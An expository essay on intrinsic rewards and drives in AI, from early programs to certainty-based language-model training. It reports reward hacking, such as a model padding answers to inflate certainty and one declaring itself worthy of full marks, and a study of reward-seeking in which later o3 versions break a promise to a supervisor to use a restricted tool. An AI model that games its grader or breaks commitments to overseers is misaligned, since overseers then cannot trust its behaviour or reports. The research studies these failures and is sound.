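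The labels offer a simpler explanation for the effect of surprise. After a mismatch, accuracy on the first image is 0, so a single match in the next batch counts as an improvement. The chance of at least one match is 50% with one more image and 94% with four. After a match, accuracy is 100%, and more images can only lower it. The reward therefore favours exploring after mismatches, whatever the signal is called.

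Pride in these agents depends on success as the experimenters labelled it. The confidence value used to calculate surprise is a random number between 0.8 and 1, chosen to represent a well-trained system, rather than an output of the network.

### Training a language model on its own certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, took confidence from the model itself and made it the only reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For one position in the text it is

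c = −(1/V) × sum over all tokens of ln(V × p)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p is a token's probability. The score for an answer is the average over its positions.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. If one token has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 0.43. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 2.08. The formula doesn't take into account which token is right, so a model that gives the wrong token 97% also scores 2.08.

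Intuitor has the model write seven answers to each problem and compares their certainty scores. If three of the answers score 20, 22 and 24, training makes the one with 24 more likely and the one with 20 less likely. This improves the model as long as its more certain answers are more often right, as they tend to be before training begins.

The problems came from a set of 7,500 competition mathematics questions. The table compares Intuitor with a method that trained on the same problems and rewarded correct answers. Both started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

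| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which neither model had trained on. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format, so much of that gain must have come from learning to give a usable answer.

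Zhao and colleagues also found that the reward could fail when a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This easy text raised the answer's average certainty, but the model's accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear in their run when the scoring model changed along with the model in training, and they concluded that changing the two together prevented such exploitation.

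### When certainty rises and accuracy falls

Longer runs have contradicted that conclusion. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models using self-certainty and two related measures as rewards. Most improved for about 20 updates and then declined, some to below where they had started. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little at any point.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
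|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 updates, the model presented more of its answers properly but got no more of them right. After 40, it got 30 fewer right. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often show that a model is reconsidering, also became rarer in most models. Zhang and colleagues think that losing some of these words helps a rambling model finish, but losing more makes it settle on its first idea.

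Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In one answer from late in training, it had to list the divisors of 284. It worked out that 284/2 is 142 and checked its list repeatedly, but still left out 142, with higher certainty than at its best point in training.

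The result depends partly on the starting model. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found that Intuitor brought three Qwen2.5 models down to 0% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base still had 81% of its peak accuracy when training stopped. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same divergence in programming, with certainty rising steeply as performance worsened. A penalty for moving too far from the original model slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

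He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as *sharpening*, in which internal rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to produce. Their clearest case is a reward for agreeing with the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various others the rest of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, its share grows from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 8%. If the right answer had been the most common at the start, the same process would have made the model appear to be learning mathematics.

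They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right for only three problems. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Training on one problem can still help with another. When the model was trained on any one of six problems for which the most confident answers were mostly wrong, it improved on two problems it had not seen.

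In their comparison of five internal rewards, self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that also degraded least for Joarder and colleagues, so the choice of model may explain much of the apparent disagreement. Careful tuning also delayed collapse, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates under their most stable settings, which used a reward for agreement.

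### Making certainty a better reward

Lu and colleagues propose SIF, a stricter way to compare answers. It sorts the certainty scores within each answer from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows. One answer beats another only if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. A few very confident passages are therefore no longer enough to earn a reward for an otherwise doubtful answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy across 12 tests averaged 39.2% before training, 43.5% at the best point in training with Intuitor and 45.3% at the end of training with SIF. But SIF doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it can still reward one that is confidently wrong throughout.

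Joarder and colleagues reward a model for both its certainty and the agreement between its answers. Rewarding agreement alone worked until update 120, but accuracy on GSM8K then fell from 71.8% to zero by update 140. The model had begun to write long texts that all ended in the same answer. The combined reward lasted longer but failed by update 260. Adding a penalty on the 2% of tokens that did most to narrow the model's choices kept final accuracy at 89% to 100% of its peak in four models. These are single runs of at most 340 updates, so they are better evidence that the penalty delays failure than that it prevents it.

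Other remedies restore an external check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists methods that use confidence to adjust training but still take their main reward from a verifier. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) shifts weight from poorly supported answers towards labelled examples. For robots, *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) combines self-certainty with rewards for completing parts of the task. He and colleagues recommend problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a program can run code or test a proposed integral at a few points, and the model's confidence doesn't affect how reliable these checks are.

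A verifier does not by itself make a model's confidence accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct answers also leads to overconfidence, because nothing in the reward discourages a model from putting all its probability on a single answer that worked. Its confidence then stays high even when it is wrong. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) therefore compares the model's prediction of its own success with the verifier's result. Self-certainty rewards confident success and overconfident failure equally, but this comparison separates them. It also identifies correct answers that the model doubted and failures that it predicted.

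### Which reward depends on success

If a robot's gripper breaks and its success rate at lifting cups falls from 90% to 30%, it will get no reward for growing competence at lifting until it starts to lift more cups, perhaps by learning to use both arms. The robot's empowerment also falls, because it can no longer bring about some of the states it used to. It can regain some empowerment without lifting anything, by moving to a spot where more objects are within reach. Its certainty need not fall, and if certainty is the reward, training can make the robot more certain of the grip that no longer works.

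A reward for competence, unlike a reward for confidence, requires real success, but only if the test of success is sound. A robot that counts a cup as lifted whenever its hand goes up will get the same reward even if its gripper is broken.

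## Who chooses the drives

In almost every design so far, a person wrote the drive by hand and then watched what the machine did with it. Bozinovski described the inborn values in his network as coming from a genetic environment, but a designer still had to supply the numbers. The effects of a handwritten drive are hard to predict. In Merrick's comparison, for example, none of the rewards led the Lego crab to walk. Around 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed that the designer define success and use a search to find the reward that best brings it about.

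### Searching for a reward

Their framework separates two quantities that designers usually treat as one. *Fitness*, F, is the designer's score for an agent's whole life. The reward function, r, produces the signals that the agent learns from. The best reward function is

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the history of one agent learning with reward r in one environment, and the average runs over a range of environments. The agent never receives F.

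In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe a test on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent learns by Q-learning, and its reward can depend only on whether it has just eaten and on the state of the two boxes. The experimenters tried 54,000 such reward functions.

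In one version, each agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The table compares the best reward function in that version with the best one that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
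| Hungry, any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The rewards in the first column make opening even an empty box worthwhile, because the penalty shrinks for one step. An agent with these rewards spends the first half of its life playing with the boxes, so it already knows the way to them when the food appears. In a second version, food was available from the start and the agent lived for 10,000 steps. The best reward function in that version gave a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box.

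In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best one that rewarded only eating, on average over 200 sampled environments. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, while an agent with the best reward function ran back and forth and ate from both. A box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually takes fewer.

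The search found that an agent must open boxes to eat, which was true in all the environments. Each agent still had to learn where the boxes were. This suggests why evolution might have made handling objects rewarding for Harlow's monkeys. But the experimenters helped the search considerably by choosing the few features that a reward could depend on and by setting the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile.

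### Why the designer's goal can be a poor reward

An agent with unlimited experience and computing power would do best with fitness as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that other rewards help because real agents have limits. The agent on the grid starts out knowing nothing and has a short life. If the only reward is for eating, it gets no useful signal until it happens to reach a box, open it and eat in the right order. A reward for opening boxes divides the task into stages, as Minsky had recommended, but here a search chose the stages.

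The small penalty for hunger shows the effect of the agent's limits more clearly. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward at every step cannot change which behaviour is best, since all behaviour loses the same amount. A perfect planner would therefore not need the penalty, but it changes how this agent learns. The agent's estimates all start near zero, so each hungry step makes the action it has just tried look slightly worse than the untried ones, and the agent tries those next.

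### When an added reward misleads

A drive that helps an agent learn can also distract it from its task afterwards. Agents with some of the 54,000 reward functions kept both boxes open for more of the time than agents with the best one, but they ate less because they did not stop to take the food. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a similar problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

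One reply is to use a bonus that fades as the agent learns, like the one Caron and colleagues studied, but the agent may form bad habits before the bonus is gone. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed another kind of added reward, which can stay forever without changing which policy is best.

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

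f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a life that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term also cancels, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

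Suppose γ is 0.9, and a robot on its way to a charger passes from a hall with a potential of 2 to a corridor with a potential of 5. The reward for stepping into the corridor is 0.9 × 5 − 2, or 2.5, which gives the robot an immediate signal that it is getting closer. The reward for going back is 0.9 × 2 − 5, or −3.2. If the robot paces between hall and corridor forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is −2, the same as for any other route from the hall. A plain bonus of 2.5 for each step forward, with no penalty for going back, would have rewarded the robot for pacing.

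If the potential of each state equals the best return available from it, the robot needs to look only one step ahead to act perfectly. But a designer who knew those returns would have little need for a learning agent. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so an agent that stops learning early may settle on a bad one if the potential is misleading. Most curiosity bonuses fall outside the guarantee. A reward for prediction error, for example, depends on what the agent has already seen, and the agent keeps the reward after leaving the state.

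### Learning the reward

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is practical on a small grid, but a reward computed by a neural network can have millions of adjustable weights. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues replaced the search with gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust every weight at once. In their method, the agent first updates its policy using the reward network. The program then calculates how a small change in the network would have altered that update, and how the altered policy would have scored on the designer's own measure:

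change in reward weights = β × (effect of policy on score) × (effect of reward weights on policy)

Here β sets the step size. If a slightly larger reward for opening boxes would have produced a policy under which the agent eats more, the program increases that reward.

In work from 2020, Zheng's group trained such a network over many agents' lifetimes. Each new agent began with an untrained policy and learned only from the network's rewards. When the task was to find a goal hidden in a set of rooms, the network learned to reward visiting unexplored places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward returning to it. Curiosity emerged, without a hand-written rule, because agents that explored first scored better over their lifetimes.

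A learned reward can overfit its training environments, just as a policy can. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by judging each candidate reward in separate validation environments. The agent never trains in these environments, and the search receives only the agent's scores from them. This differs from Ng's kind of shaping because it aims to steer the agent away from policies that overfit the training environments.

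### Goals the agent sets itself

All these methods keep an outside score. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that without one, the search could settle on a reward that is at its maximum everywhere. Gershman still wants agents to choose their own goals, and looks for a measure that would let them do so without deceiving themselves.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen without such a measure. Zhong had a language model with about two billion parameters rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as its reward. The 60 runs all ended somewhat differently. In some, the model claimed to have feelings. In one it produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and in another it learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, and its design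 does not isolate which choices caused which outcomes.

Gershman's agent gets a reward of 1 for being in its chosen goal state and 0 elsewhere. It keeps an estimate, V̂, of the return it expects from each state. It then chooses the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the terms

δ = reward + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The last two terms have the same form as Ng's extra reward, with the agent's own estimate as the potential. They cancel in the same way, which leaves

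U = V − V̂

where V is the return the agent would actually get. An agent that maximises U for a fixed goal therefore pursues it as efficiently as one that maximises V, provided that the estimate stays fixed meanwhile. The two differ in which goals they choose, as in this constructed example.

| Goal | Expected return, V̂ | Actual return, V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the near door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
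| Open the far door | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Enter a room with no way in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry a full tray | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The agent chooses the far door. Once it has learned what to expect there, U falls to zero and it chooses something else. Rating every state highly would not help it for long, because its expectations would rise to match.

This is close to James's definition of self-esteem, but uses a difference instead of a ratio. It has the same loophole, because an agent could score well by keeping its expectations low. Gershman answers that slow learning reduces the agent's actual return. That lowers its score only if the measure gives some weight to V as well as U, which he suggests.

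The tray example shows another weakness. The agent overestimates how well it will do, so trying would bring disappointment, and the measure leads it to avoid finding out. Gershman counts this in the theory's favour, because people also avoid information that may lower their expectations, such as a genetic test for Huntington's disease. In a robot it would be a defect much like the one in Faught's patient, who never tested whether admitting a fault would hurt. The agent also has to predict V before it has tried a goal, and Gershman says the framework is not yet a working algorithm.

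### Drives that correct one another

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, September 2026), a research agenda, looks for combinations of familiar intrinsic rewards in which each makes up for another's failures. DIAYN, for instance, rewards an agent for having skills that an observer can tell apart. An agent in the middle of a circular field can earn this reward by taking one short step in a different direction for each skill. Adding a reward for novelty would push those skills outwards. A novelty reward alone would not encourage distinct skills, which DIAYN does.

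His fullest example is an agent that changes the pixels of an image. Rewarded for empowerment alone, it may produce something like static, since random-looking pixels are easy to control and allow many outcomes. A reward for structure, which is high when one part of the image helps to predict another, rules out static but permits the same checkerboard every time. A reward for variety between images rules out the repeated checkerboard. Belikov adds the three together and subtracts a cost for each change, because otherwise the agent could flip a pixel from black to white and back forever:

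R = α × empowerment + β × structure + γ × diversity − λ × cost

In this formula γ is just a weight, and someone still has to choose all four weights. Belikov accepts that the agent may end up cycling through a limited family of patterned images.

He doubts that better rewards alone can prevent what he calls "camping on a toy", in which an agent keeps operating some easily controlled object with many settings. He proposes changing the agent's world instead, so that every action uses energy and an agent low on energy moves more weakly and less predictably. The agent then has less control over what happens next, so its empowerment falls. This gives it a reason to leave the toy and eat, even without a specific reward for eating.

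Other agents might also interrupt the camping by competing for the toy or making it less predictable, but they could instead divide the toys between them. Two agents could even become each other's toys. If one sends random messages and the other always gives a predictable reply to each, the sender has a lot of control over what it observes next, though neither agent has done anything useful.

Belikov proposes to test the energy idea with predators and prey in a world that also contains a controllable toy and a noisy television. He would measure, among other things, the time spent on toys and the energy level at which a predator starts to hunt. He has published no results yet. If the method works, the designer will specify the conditions under which a drive is useful instead of writing the drive itself.

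### Drives that nobody wrote

Training can also give a machine a tendency that no designer intended. When developers train language models on tasks such as programming, an automatic *grader* scores each attempt, and the score is the reward signal. A model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

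Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and the model's users or developers preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure is

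grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader and negative for one that ignores its grader and follows its users. The comparison matters because documents about a style can make any model use that style more, regardless of who is supposed to prefer it. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

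Across 14 programming evaluations, the average grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without the tool.

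| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty in that condition is poor evidence of how it would behave with a different grader or with none.

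Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or the developers, and each showed the expected preference on a set of short programming tasks. A model that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. These checks make it more likely that the gap measures what it is supposed to, but they do not establish that every model trained this way will develop one. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

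An informal account from Redwood Research helps explain why training might produce a tendency to follow the grader. On this account, a pattern of thought spreads during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and its final strength also depends on how common it was at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues turn similar reasoning into a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures on each trait. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes the tendency more likely to emerge. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments.

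In a constructed example, a model can use either a trick specific to each environment or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each trick starts with a weight of 1,000 and the general strategy with a weight of 1, and the model favours whichever has the greater weight. Training consists of 100 updates, divided equally among the environments. Each update in an environment adds 10% to the weight of every approach that works there.

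| Number of environments | Updates per trick | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | about 117,000 | about 13,800 |
| 20 | 5 | about 1,600 | about 13,800 |

The general strategy gains from all 100 updates in both cases, while each trick gains only from the updates in its own environment. With 20 environments, the strategy wins despite starting out a thousand times rarer. The model in *Physics of RL* similarly shows that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. Real training is more complicated, because a model may guess wrongly about what its grader will reward, and reasoning about the grader takes more effort than using a simple trick.

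Similarly, the search on the grid of boxes favoured a reward for opening boxes because opening them was useful wherever they stood. The environments used to train language models may have little in common except that something scores the result.

This makes the tendency hard to remove. When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training environments in which that goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward in the new environments too. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, the added variety may even strengthen the tendency.

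## What the early designs and the later research share

Early designers chose their machines' drives, whereas no one set out to make language models follow their graders. The designers had very different purposes for their machines, and those purposes largely determined what each drive measured.

### What the drives were for

Colby wanted his programs to go wrong the way patients do, so their variables had to respond to what troubles patients, such as conflicting beliefs and, in PARRY, insults.

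The Air Force hoped that networks of simple units would have some of the flexibility of a brain. A single unit can't detect whether the whole machine has succeeded, so the engineers needed quantities it could measure locally. Goodyear's artificial neurons measured the pulses going in and out, and Klopf's measured their own excitation. Klopf noted that other researchers usually began with the goals of the whole system and asked what kind of network would reach them. He instead gave the neuron a goal and then asked how a network of such neurons would behave, though the answer might be of no use to the Air Force.

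Andreae and Gaines had a practical use in mind. A controller that adapts to one environment after another can need less storage than one that must be ready for all of them at once. Its builders can't know in advance what will count as success in each environment, so STeLLA took its success signal from outside, through the reward light. By the time of PURR-PUSS, Andreae wanted a machine that people could teach. PURR-PUSS measured novelty, which a teacher can supply just by showing it something new.

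Musicolour had to keep a performer from repeating himself, so it measured his repetition, not its own learning. Lenat wanted AM to discover mathematics, where no teacher could tell it which concept to study next, so AM rated its possible tasks before carrying them out.

Most later designers have wanted agents to learn faster when task rewards are rare. Barto points out that in many problems the reward signal is zero until the end of a long series of actions. An intrinsic reward can guide learning in the meantime, but only if the agent can calculate it along the way and in almost any environment. The later drives seem so much more abstract than the early ones largely because prediction errors and visit counts meet that requirement, while insults and prime numbers do not.

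In the longer term, Barto, Singh and Lewis also want agents to gather knowledge and skills that will help with tasks nobody has specified yet. Andreae and Gaines wanted something close to this, but STeLLA was supposed to adapt to each environment in turn, while the later agents are supposed to keep their skills and use them in new ones.

The aim also affects how easily a designer can test whether a drive works. An Atari game keeps score, so researchers can run the same agent with and without curiosity and compare the totals. Colby needed psychiatrists to judge his program, and the designer of a light show needs an audience to judge the show. A few recent studies, such as the comparison of 20 intrinsic rewards with the behaviour of fruit flies, have returned to modelling living things, and they also lack a ready-made score.

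### The drives side by side

The table below compares five early drives with their nearest later counterparts on the same four questions. The early drive comes first in each pair. The entry for self-esteem describes the constructed example of the patient who hates his father.

| Drive | What it measures | Signal | What the signal changes | Satisfied without success by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-esteem**, simulated patient (1960s) | Conflict between a belief and a prohibition | A level that falls with conflict | The belief in use now | Rewriting the belief |
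| **Competence**, PSI (1990s) | Success and failure at meeting needs | A level that slowly leaks | The need it attends to now | Trivial successes |
| **Emotion**, Bozinovski's network (1981) | The network's own weights for the new situation | A positive or negative value | Later choices | Going round a loop that grows more pleasant |
| **Self-certainty**, Intuitor (2025) | How uneven the model's own probabilities are | A reward for the more certain answers | Later answers | Confident mistakes |
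| **Boredom**, Musicolour (1950s) | How loud one kind of note has recently been | A rising threshold | Whether the lights come on now | Alternating two dull patterns |
| **Learning progress**, Schmidhuber (1991) | The fall in prediction error | A reward | Later actions | Chance variation that looks like progress |
| **Novelty**, PURR-PUSS (1970s) | Whether an event has followed this context before | An open tap in memory | Which way it goes now | Random sounds |
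| **Visit-count bonus** (1990s onwards) | How often the agent has tried an action in a state | A reward that shrinks | Later actions | Static |
| **Interest**, AM (1976) | The reasons for a task and the worth of its concepts | A priority | The next task | The same reason in different words |
| **Competence progress**, CURIOUS (2019) | The change in success rate on a kind of goal | A probability of practice | The next goal | Lucky and unlucky streaks |

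PURR-PUSS and the visit count come closest to measuring the same thing. They differ mainly in how quickly the novelty signal fades. In the bell example, PURR-PUSS's signal stopped after the second ring, but a visit-count bonus that starts at 1 is still 0.71 on the second visit and 0.58 on the third.

The two self-esteem machines are less alike than they seem. Failing at a task lowers competence in PSI, but the simulated patient's self-esteem would not change even if he failed at everything, as long as he had no forbidden beliefs.

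The pairs for boredom and novelty show the most important difference in mechanism. The early signal acts directly on what the machine does next, while the later one is a reward and has to change the agent's policy first. Acting directly is faster, as it was for the rats that slowed down as soon as they were no longer hungry. But a reward is much easier to reuse. A designer can replace a visit count with learning progress without changing the rest of the agent, whereas PURR-PUSS's tap would be useless in AM, which has nothing for it to connect to. Because rewards can be swapped this way, researchers were able to try 20 drives in one simulated fly.

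CURIOUS is an exception among the later designs because it uses its measure of progress only to choose the next goal. In that respect, it works more like AM than like Schmidhuber's agent.

Many of the weaknesses in the last column come from the measurement, so two designs can share a weakness even if neither influenced the other.

### What remains without the name

In 1976, the year of Lenat's thesis, the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which criticized, among other things, naming parts of a program after human abilities. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher has assumed what he needs to demonstrate and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034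 and seeing whether it still convinced anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. GOAL was another of his examples.

McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". In a commentary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine explains that the labels describe what a programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted that he made the mistakes he was ridiculing.

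We can try his advice on self-esteem. In the example of the patient, G1 falls when a stored belief conflicts with a stored prohibition, and rises when the program rewrites the belief. Someone who saw only this description might guess that G1 stood for guilt or consistency, but probably not self-esteem, which in people also depends on achievement and on what others think of them. Colby's program reportedly had a separate monitor for well-being, but if both monitors respond to the same events and trigger the same rules, their names alone don't make them different variables.

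The word "curiosity" fits some machines better than others. Grey Walter's tortoise has no variable to rename. In Schmidhuber's 1991 agent, the variable renamed G2 is the recent fall in prediction error. Whatever that variable is called, the agent goes to things it can learn about and leaves them once it has learned them, which is a good part of what people mean by curiosity. The word fits his 1990 agent less well, because that agent can watch static forever.

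Boredom is harder to judge because Musicolour and AM each match only part of it. In Musicolour, the threshold G3 rises when one kind of note continues, much as repetition bores a person. But a bored person would look for something else to do, and Musicolour can only stop responding. AM does look for something else when no task meets its threshold, but that threshold rises after every completed task, even when the tasks have been varied, so repetition is not the cause. Schmidhuber also wrote of boredom, but his 1990 agent has no separate variable for it.

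Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, could reply to McDermott that a variable deserves its name if it responds to the right events and has the right consequences. McDermott left room for this reply, since he held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent". PARRY's anger is a reasonable example. It rises after an insult, fades over the next few exchanges, leads to hostile replies and, when high enough, makes sympathy look insincere. Many people could probably recognize it as anger from that description.

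It is hard to decide how many causes and effects a variable must share with a human feeling to deserve its name. Human anger also raises the heart rate and can last for years, and PARRY's does neither. It seems more sensible to say which of the causes and effects a variable has than to decide whether it deserves the name. Colby also used the name to identify the human quantity that he thought worked this way, so that other researchers would know what to look for in patients. An engineer who only wants a robot to explore doesn't need the name and could call the variable G2.

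A mechanism's causes and effects may not settle every question about what to call it. Klopf meant "pleasure" literally, holding that a neuron's depolarisation is itself the experience of elementary pleasure. An experiment can show that a neuron acts to increase its depolarisation, but it can't show in the same way that the neuron enjoys it.

The names of later measures need the same scrutiny. "Self-certainty" suggests a judgement about the answer, but a language model can raise the score by padding the answer with easy text. "Competence" in Merrick's Lego robot had little to do with success at a goal. The "grader gap" used to study reward-seeking in o3 is a more carefully chosen label, because it implies little beyond the difference being measured.

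Mitchell extends McDermott's criticism to the word "learning" and to benchmarks named after the skills that researchers hope they test. She also objects to a remark by David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. She recognises that experts may use such language as shorthand, but argues that it misleads the public and can influence the experts too. Silver's remark remains fairly apt even if the program's parts are given neutral names, because AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chances, which changes with the position and affects its moves, much as a player's expectation does. On Mitchell's account, though, the program lacks a human idea of what a game is or what it means to win one.

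Avoiding human names has a drawback too, because the replacements can be hard to understand. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, a 2025 review of programs that keep records of their own reasoning, gives the example of "copySMUtoBCPUinput", a label used in a system called CARINA. Few people will understand this label, although no one will mistake it for a human thought. The review also notes that human-sounding labels can have precise technical definitions. Readers then have to remember to use the definition instead of the everyday meaning.

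### Influence, shared ancestors and coincidence

Later researchers mention few early machines when they introduce their work on intrinsic motivation. Barto names Lenat's AM, Schmidhuber's curious agents and Sutton's bonus for untried actions. Barto, Singh and Lewis also mention AM, and trace the reinforcement learning approach to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. AM is the only machine from before 1990 in either passage, and Colby, Andreae and the neuromime reports do not appear.

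These are short introductions, and Barto refers readers elsewhere for a full review of motivation in artificial agents, so an omission proves little. A mention doesn't prove influence either, since Barto presents AM as an earlier example of the idea but does not say that he got the idea from it. He writes that his own work on the subject began when he and his colleagues saw a use for new developments in reinforcement learning, especially methods for building skills out of simpler actions.

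The link from Klopf to Barto and Sutton is much better documented. A first-hand account in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding of Academic Research* describes their first project together, an evaluation of the scientific merit of Klopf's theory. The theory was well outside mainstream science and engineering. The funding let them examine it critically and compare it with the long history of research on learning.

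Sutton and Barto kept Klopf's emphasis on maximising. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton said that intelligence is about optimising, and Barto recalled Minsky's comment that homeostatic systems are "really good at doing nothing". But the theory changed a good deal. Standard reinforcement learning has a special reinforcement signal, separate from ordinary excitation and inhibition. Klopf had criticised earlier researchers for giving their networks such a signal, because it divided the "teacher" from the rest of the system.

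Klopf's explanation of curiosity did not become the standard one either. He thought people explore because they need stimulation, and rejected the idea of a "need to understand". Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress is closer to the idea Klopf rejected.

Near the end of his 1972 report, Klopf cites Andreae's STeLLA and Doran's pleasure-seeking automaton as robotics research that used variables similar to pleasure and pain. This is weak evidence that STeLLA helped to shape Klopf's own theory, because he has already set the theory out by then and traces it to an analogy between brains and societies. An article on Towards Data Science reports that Sutton and Barto, in their 2018 textbook, describe Andreae's pioneering work as not well known.

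Klopf's references include neither Colby nor the Air Force's neuromime reports. He published his theory before he worked at Wright-Patterson, the Ohio base where Steele had overseen the neuromime contracts, so his job there is not evidence that the neuromime work influenced the theory.

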